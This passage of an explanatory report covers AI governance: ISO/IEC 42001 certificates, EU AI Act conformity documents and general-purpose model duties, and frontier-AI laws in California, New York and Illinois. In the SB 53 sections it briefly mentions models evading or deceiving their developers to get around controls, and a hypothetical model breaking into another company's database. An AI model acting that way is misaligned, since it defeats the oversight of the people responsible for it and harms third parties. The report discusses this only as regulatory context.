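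Some model developers publish the scope of their certificates. IBM have one for the management system behind their Granite language models. A company that builds a medical chatbot on Granite can cite the certificate as evidence of how IBM manage the model, but the chatbot needs its own assessment. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app as certified, and anyone can look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an online database. In November 2024, AWS announced a certificate for four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models. A year later AWS passed their first surveillance audit "with no findings", a result that covers only the parts the auditors examined.

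Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that Schellman, an ANAB-accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. The announcement presents the certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". This means that an outsider found a process for testing, whatever the test results were. The announcement refers readers to the certificate on Anthropic's Trust Center and does not give the scope. An Anthropic support article lists the certificate for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and deals with consumer products elsewhere. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms an entry from October 2025, again without a scope. Whether the certificate covers the training of new models or the free version of Claude can be determined only from the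 scope wording on the certificate itself.

It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Bologa lists the company as a holder, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table it updated in July, has columns for two ISO standards on security and privacy and none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may hold a certificate that it leaves out of the table, so a customer who needs one should ask to see it.

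### Does certification improve anything?

The case for certification is fairly strong even if it only establishes facts about process. Without it, every customer would have to send its own questionnaire, and most could not inspect the supplier's records. One competent auditor can do that for all of them. Preparing for the audit also makes a company decide who is responsible for what, which many had not done. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told Bologa that standards gave the firm structure for managing risk while legislation struggled to keep pace. However, Bologa expects that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, so the lack of a certificate may reflect a small budget rather than poor management.

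Researchers have studied whether companies behave better after being certified to older standards built on the same plan. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar ones that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. These results are impressive, but they concern the health of the business. A company can sell more because its products got better or because customers like the certificate. Matching also accounts only for differences the researchers could measure, and well-run firms may be more inclined to seek certification.

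The research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, comes closer to the question because it measures pollution. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations among about 3,700 American facilities. Their *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) followed a panel of over 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did, after accounting for each facility's record and for the fact that facilities choose whether to join. But Barla (2007) used monthly data on 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec and found that certification did not reduce discharges of suspended solids.

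These mixed results may arise partly because companies do very different things to earn the same certificate. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than certified facilities that implemented it poorly. If the same holds for AI, the average effect of certification will be a poor guide to any one supplier, and a buyer would learn more from a few records, such as the last three impact assessments, than from the certificate.

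ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is the standard most closely related to ISO/IEC 42001, but the research on it is thinner. Much of that research uses share prices or company accounts, which are easy to obtain, whereas companies often don't disclose security breaches. If a company's share price rises after it announces its certification, that shows investors liked the news, but not that the company became harder to hack.

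There appears to be no comparable study of outcomes for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard dates from December 2023, so even its earliest adopters have had little time to show a change, and Aventra put the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400. The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Researchers could test the effects of ISO 14001 because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they hold a certificate. Nobody collects similar data on wrongly refused loans or harmful chatbot answers from both certified and uncertified companies.

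## What does EU conformity documentation show?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding law, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose the software firm with the loan-scoring system wants to sell it to banks in France and Germany. Under the Act, the firm is the system's provider and each bank is a deployer.

Most of the paperwork applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines using two annexes. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that performs a safety function in one of these products can be high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.

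The Act treats each of the firm's three products differently. The system that scores individuals for loans is high-risk under Annex III. The fraud detector is not, because the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The customer-service chatbot isn't high-risk either, but Article 50 requires the firm to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

### The steps to market

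The firm must complete seven steps to sell the loan-scoring system under the high-risk rules. Some systems also need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

| Step | What the provider does | Who can normally see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Writes and follows procedures for design, testing, data and incidents | Authorities, and any notified body |
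| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Compiles the file described in Annex IV | Authorities, and any notified body |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Explains the system to deployers | Deployers, and the public for most Annex III systems |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Checks the system against the requirements, or has a notified body do so | Authorities |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Signs a statement that the system conforms | Authorities, and the public for most Annex III systems |
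| CE marking (Article 48) | Puts the CE mark on the system or its documents | Everyone |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enters an Annex III system in an EU database | The public, with exceptions |

Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 13 sets legal requirements for the instructions for use on many points that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the organisation. The firm must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, the oversight it needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A bank should therefore be able to learn from the instructions that the firm tested its model only on salaried people.

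The declaration of conformity is a short, signed document that identifies the system and the provider, lists any harmonised standards the provider relied on, and names the notified body if one took part. The provider issues it under its sole responsibility. According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an independent guide, the provider must keep it for ten years and show it to national authorities on request.

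The CE mark is also the provider's own claim. No EU official awards it, and it isn't a grade for quality. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number goes beside the mark, so a mark with no number usually means the provider assessed its own product.

### What the technical file contains

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 4 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 11(1)*, a law firm's copy of the annex, begins with details that identify the system: its intended purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, and the other hardware and software it interacts with. A reader can use these details to check whether a test result belongs to the system now on sale.

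The entries that matter most for judging behaviour concern testing, data, accuracy and oversight.

| Subject | What Annex IV asks for | For the loan-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, logs, and dated and signed reports | A trial on past loans, with a report signed by the head of testing |
| Data | Where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Records of salaried borrowers from four banks |
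| Accuracy | The measures and why they suit the system, the expected overall accuracy, and accuracy for specific groups | Separate figures for salaried and self-employed applicants |
| Oversight | An assessment of the human oversight needed, including ways to help deployers interpret the output | How a loan officer sees the main factors behind a score and overrides it |

The European Commission's *Annex 4* also requires test results to cover "potentially discriminatory impacts". In the same file, the provider describes its risk management, cybersecurity measures, planned changes and arrangements for monitoring the system after sale.

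The demand for group figures can reveal a good deal. Suppose the firm does test self-employed people, who make up a third of a bank's applicants. The system classifies 90% of salaried applicants correctly but only 72% of the self-employed:

(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 72%) = 84%

A sales brochure could give only the 84% figure, but the file also needs the 72% figure if the firm intends the system for self-employed applicants. If the firm has never tested the system on these applicants, it should either do so or limit the intended purpose to salaried applicants.

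Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy score, however. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider makes the first judgement on whether 72% is appropriate. The European Commission's *Article 11* lets smaller companies give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept, so a shorter file from a small supplier isn't necessarily a sign of evasion.

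### Who checks the system

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit, jobs and education, providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems before sale. This procedure, called internal control, does not involve an outside inspector.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces that procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical file to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with the file. ISO and IEC would call this a first-party check.

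A notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical file, and it can get access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run adequate tests itself. It also carries out periodic audits afterwards.

| Type of system | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | Internal control, with no notified body |
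| Annex III, point 1: biometrics | Internal control or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Section A: products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, often with a notified body |
| Annex I, Section B: cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | The sector's own rules, with little of the AI Act applying directly |

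For biometrics, the provider's choice depends on standards. *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* lists the cases that require a notified body, such as when the provider applied only part of a harmonised standard, or when no harmonised standards or common specifications exist. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself to fill a gap. For systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

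Some product laws let a maker assess its own product instead of using an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the maker has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No full set of these standards exists yet, so the option is mostly theoretical for now.

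For loan scoring, by contrast, the firm can use internal control whether or not any standard exists, and the Act gives it no option of an outside assessor. If a supplier advertises an "AI Act certificate" for credit scoring, a bank should ask what the document is, because the Act's procedure for such systems doesn't produce a certificate.

### Why the type of standard matters

A provider doesn't have to follow any standard. It can argue in its own way that its system meets Articles 8 to 15, but a regulator may disagree about what is "appropriate". Conforming to a harmonised standard reduces that risk by creating a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

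Private bodies write the standards, so the law adds a public check before a standard can create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission requests the standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that the presumption extends only to requirements covered by the standard or the part of it that the provider follows. A cybersecurity standard, for example, would create no presumption about training data.

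This process is well behind schedule. The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

The first standard for high-risk AI systems to be finished is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. Older articles call it prEN 18286, where "pr" marks a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after it was cited in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October.

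EN 18286 helps a provider show that it has the right procedures. It doesn't settle whether the provider's training data are representative enough or its model is accurate enough, and those are the questions on which providers most need guidance.

As of October 2026, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate did not give a firm the presumption of conformity with the AI Act's high-risk rules, because EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for those rules. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, but "EN" only means that the European bodies adopted the text. SIST's edition shows that they adopted it without modification, and it has no annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), links that standard to the Act and to the Commission's requests.

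The term "harmonized structure", which ISO and IEC use to describe ISO/IEC 42001, adds to the confusion. It means that the standard shares clause numbers and core definitions with their other management standards, and it has nothing to do with EU law. The Act also sets the objectives that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open, namely protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Much of the firm's existing work on risk assessment and record-keeping will still be useful, but the firm has to check that work against Article 17.

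One campaign group objected to private bodies having so much influence over how a law works in practice. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

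### When the rules apply

The missing standards are one reason the high-risk rules don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, days before the original deadline for Annex III.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
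| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50 notices to people | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50 marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

As of December 2026, no provider must have a technical file or a declaration under the high-risk rules. A supplier can prepare them early, and a bank might reasonably ask for a draft, but receiving nothing does not show that the supplier has broken the law.

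A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is also exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that putting one unit on the market before then is enough to exempt the whole model. If our firm sells its system to a first bank in November 2027, it could sell the same design to a second bank in 2029 without ever compiling a technical file. Software usually changes often, which will limit this exemption, though firms and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

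A CE mark can be misleading during these years. A medical device that goes on sale in 2027 might carry a notified body's number because of medical device law, even though nobody has examined its AI under the AI Act. The declaration is better to check because it shows which laws the maker claims to have met.

Article 50 applies more widely than the high-risk rules. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that machines can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the general date for these duties unchanged.

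These notices are the simplest form of transparency. A customer who sees "You are chatting with an AI assistant" learns that she is dealing with an AI, but not how often it gives wrong answers. Providers of the general-purpose models used in such products have separate duties.

### What the documents prove, and to whom

The technical file gives a regulator good evidence of what the provider tested, what it found and when. Because the reports are signed and dated, it is hard for the provider to claim later that it didn't know the results. If the file lists 72% accuracy for self-employed applicants and the instructions for use omit that figure, the regulator can build much of a case from those two documents alone.

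The file is weaker evidence of how the system behaves in a bank, because the provider wrote it, chose the test data and probably ran the tests before any bank had connected the system to its own records. Authorities can also demand the training and test data, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. For example, an equality body with complaints about refused loans could get the figures for the self-employed.

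Outside review of the provider's file depends on someone asking for it. Under internal control, the provider doesn't send the file to anyone before the sale, so it could contain a serious mistake for years without any outsider opening it.

The public can't normally read the technical file, but some other documents will be available in the EU database. For a loan-scoring system, the entry should include the intended purpose, a short description of the inputs and operating logic, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. A journalist could compare the accuracy figures of rival systems but couldn't check them, because the test logs and the data stay with the provider.

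The EU database of high-risk AI systems also has gaps. Police and border systems are registered in a section the public can't see, critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally, and AI in Annex I products doesn't have to be registered. The database therefore gives the public little information about some of the systems with the most power over people.

The declaration proves that a named person signed a claim on the provider's behalf. The signature matters legally because a provider that breaches its duties under the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the signature adds no technical evidence, and a loan applicant cannot learn from the declaration whether her score was right. Two other duties will help her more once the high-risk rules apply. The bank will have to tell her that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about her, and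 if it refuses her a loan, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The case for self-assessment is partly practical, because the firm's own engineers know the loan-scoring system best and can recheck it after every update. Makers already assess many CE-marked goods themselves. When EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act, they also reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks in Annex III, so they limited outside assessment at first.

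Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems already excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, requiring outside assessment of every recruitment tool would add costs to an already excessive burden.

Outside assessors can also miss serious failures. The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP hid this from its auditors, and French inspectors discovered it only when they visited the factory in 2010.

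The argument against self-assessment is that the provider has a financial interest in the result. It chooses the measure, judges what level is appropriate and can't sell the system until it has passed itself. The comparison with ordinary goods is also imperfect. If a kettle gives people electric shocks, they complain to the maker. But a self-employed woman who is wrongly refused a loan has no way of knowing that the model makes more mistakes about people like her, so complaints may never reveal the problem.

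A provider can also exempt its Annex III system from the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, such as loan scoring systems, don't qualify. Providers that use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. The 2026 amendment removed the short summary of their reasons from the public entry, so outsiders will see which ground for exemption a provider relies on but not why it thinks that ground applies.

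The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that, in deciding whether to do so, the Commission has to consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will struggle to judge how well internal control is working unless authorities read a fair number of files. Delays in setting up those authorities were another of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules.

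Self-assessment seems acceptable for loan scoring if providers face a real chance of inspection. Suppose a country has 600 providers and its authority picks 30 files at random each year, then reruns the main tests. Each provider has a 5% chance of selection in any one year. Over the ten years for which it has to keep its file, the chance is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

With three inspections a year instead of 30, it falls to about 5%. The Act doesn't set a minimum number.

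## What must frontier developers publish, and who checks it?

The software firm's customer-service chatbot probably runs on another company's general-purpose model. That company may be a frontier developer, meaning it builds the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, frontier developers' duties come mainly from state laws about the risk that a model contributes to a disaster.

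California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's text.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts too. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning therefore crosses the line:

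8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that misinforms a thousand borrowers about their repayments doesn't meet this definition.

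### What the public can read

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using models internally. The developer decides what to write on each topic. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

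The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, such as dropping a safeguard, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A large developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that. Developers can put this information in a system card, the longer report that many of them already publish with a model.

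Developers can redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but they can't check the reason given.

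### What goes only to the state

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they give the office "another reasonable schedule" in writing. These summaries matter because employees can use a powerful model for months before any customer does.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which may show how many there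 were but not which companies had them.

### How California enforces the law

No official has to approve a framework or repeat a developer's tests. SB 53 relies on penalties and on the developers' own employees.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large ones may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. For example, a developer would clearly breach this rule if it announced that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons when its own tests had found the opposite. A statement that turns out to be wrong is not a breach if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

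Outsiders can rarely prove what a company knew, so protections for employees are important. A developer can't punish employees for telling the Attorney General about a violation or a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage safety risks. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

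### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow California's closely.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Framework and release reports | Required | Required, with the same contents | Required, with similar contents |
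| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

New York's law changed substantially before it was final, so older summaries are unreliable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which repealed and replaced the earlier text, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Some later summaries still give New York a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, which comes from the repealed version.

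New York has its own regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, under the section of the Act titled *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026), and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. SB 53 has no such list, and outsiders often can't work out which companies it covers because developers seldom disclose how much computing they used.

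New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement as well. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from NYU Stern's human rights centre, reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

Illinois kept an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier-model safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the authorities.

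The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is progress, roughly from the first rung of the ladder of claims to the second. But NYU Stern points out that the audits check whether a company follows its own standards. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean result doesn't show that the company's targets were good enough.

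### California's auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", and that AB 1405 sets up a state registry with standards for auditors' independence and integrity. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards, and AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting an AI audit without registering. Neither of those provisions makes a developer hire an auditor, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a duty to be audited.

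The two states' laws could complement each other. Illinois requires audits under "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California's working groups may write some of those standards for AI.

California may also place evaluators inside AI companies. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, describes AB 1, a bill she introduced on 7 December 2026. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. The bill is not yet law, and the legislature could still change any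 part of it.

### The first year under SB 53

The bill responds to a problem with incident reporting. In 2026, an incident that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face attack (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models) drew wide attention to the risk of developers losing control of their models. Her office says it is unclear whether this or any other incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

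The uncertainty comes from SB 53's wording. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's database and copied its contents, but hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer, the developer might not have to report it. AB 1 would extend the definition to recent loss-of-control incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours.

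In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The group's claim is an accusation, not a finding by the Attorney General. The dispute shows that outsiders can hold a company to specific commitments in its published framework, but also that the company can defend itself by interpreting what it wrote.

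### What the EU requires for general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market at that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The delay for high-risk systems does not affect these duties. They have no revenue threshold, so they cover many more companies than SB 53 does. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

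Article 53 requires different documents for different readers. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for a technical file containing the information listed in Annex XI, including the model's design, training process, data sources, computing and energy use, and evaluation results.

Companies that build products on the model get less information, listed in Annex XII. Our software firm would learn what tasks the model is meant for, what the usage policy forbids, how to connect the model to other software and how much text it accepts at once. Under Article 53, the information should give such companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII doesn't list test results. So the firm may have to measure for itself how often the model gets repayment terms wrong.

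Providers must publish a summary of the content used for training. The AI Office's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the Annex XI and XII documents unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the Commission published in July 2025, combines the two annexes in a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Energy use in training, for example, goes only to authorities. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing entries, but doesn't require publication. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show the AI Office another adequate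 way of meeting its obligations.

The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter also give the AI Office an unredacted risk framework and, normally by the time of release, a Model Report. The Model Report covers how the provider intends the model to behave, its risk assessments, the safeguards, any reports from outside evaluators and the reasons for going ahead with the model. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

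| | Public | Companies that build on the model | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Nothing extra | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU, all general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Annex XII information | Annex XI file on request |
| EU, systemic-risk models under the Code | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Nothing extra | Full framework, Model Report and incident reports |

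California guarantees the public more information than the EU does about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but the EU gives its regulator access to much more. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million.

### "Trust but verify"

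In 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his bill, SB 53, around the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener's office, describes the group's approach as "trust, but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but that waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of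 the three state laws, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

So far SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. If that happened, a summary every three months could be badly out of date.

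The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The writers may support SB 53 partly because some of them are close to the people who must implement it, but they acknowledge that the law shouldn't be the final step.

### Following a weak framework

The most serious problem with these state laws is that a company can fully follow its framework even if the framework is weak.

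Suppose Developer A promises "appropriate" safeguards if its experts judge that a model gives "significant" help with biological weapons. Developer B promises to run a trial in which some novices use the model and others don't, and to delay release if those using the model complete at least 20% more steps of a test procedure. B runs the trial, finds a difference of 25% and releases the model anyway. A runs no trial, and its experts judge that the model gives no significant help.

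B has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A seems to have complied, though its model may be more dangerous than B's. An Illinois auditor would report a deviation at B and might report none at A. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a vague framework carries the least legal risk.

The law and public criticism put some limits on this. SB 53 requires A to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and the Attorney General could argue that "our experts decide" doesn't meet that requirement. Critics can also embarrass A by comparing its framework with B's. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. But investors can compare two companies' revenues because both report them in dollars, while nobody can compare a threshold of "significant" with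 one of 20%.

The EU's rules are stronger in principle. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider can't defend itself by saying it followed a weak framework. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order changes. These rules only help if the AI Office has enough staff and is willing to disagree with a developer about its own model.

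Defenders of flexible rules can reply that nobody knew in 2025 what the right thresholds were. If California had written a number into law, it might have picked a bad one, and every company would have aimed for it. By letting companies publish different methods, the state can find out which ones work and then require them. On this view, weak frameworks in the first few years are partly a consequence of learning how to write strong rules.

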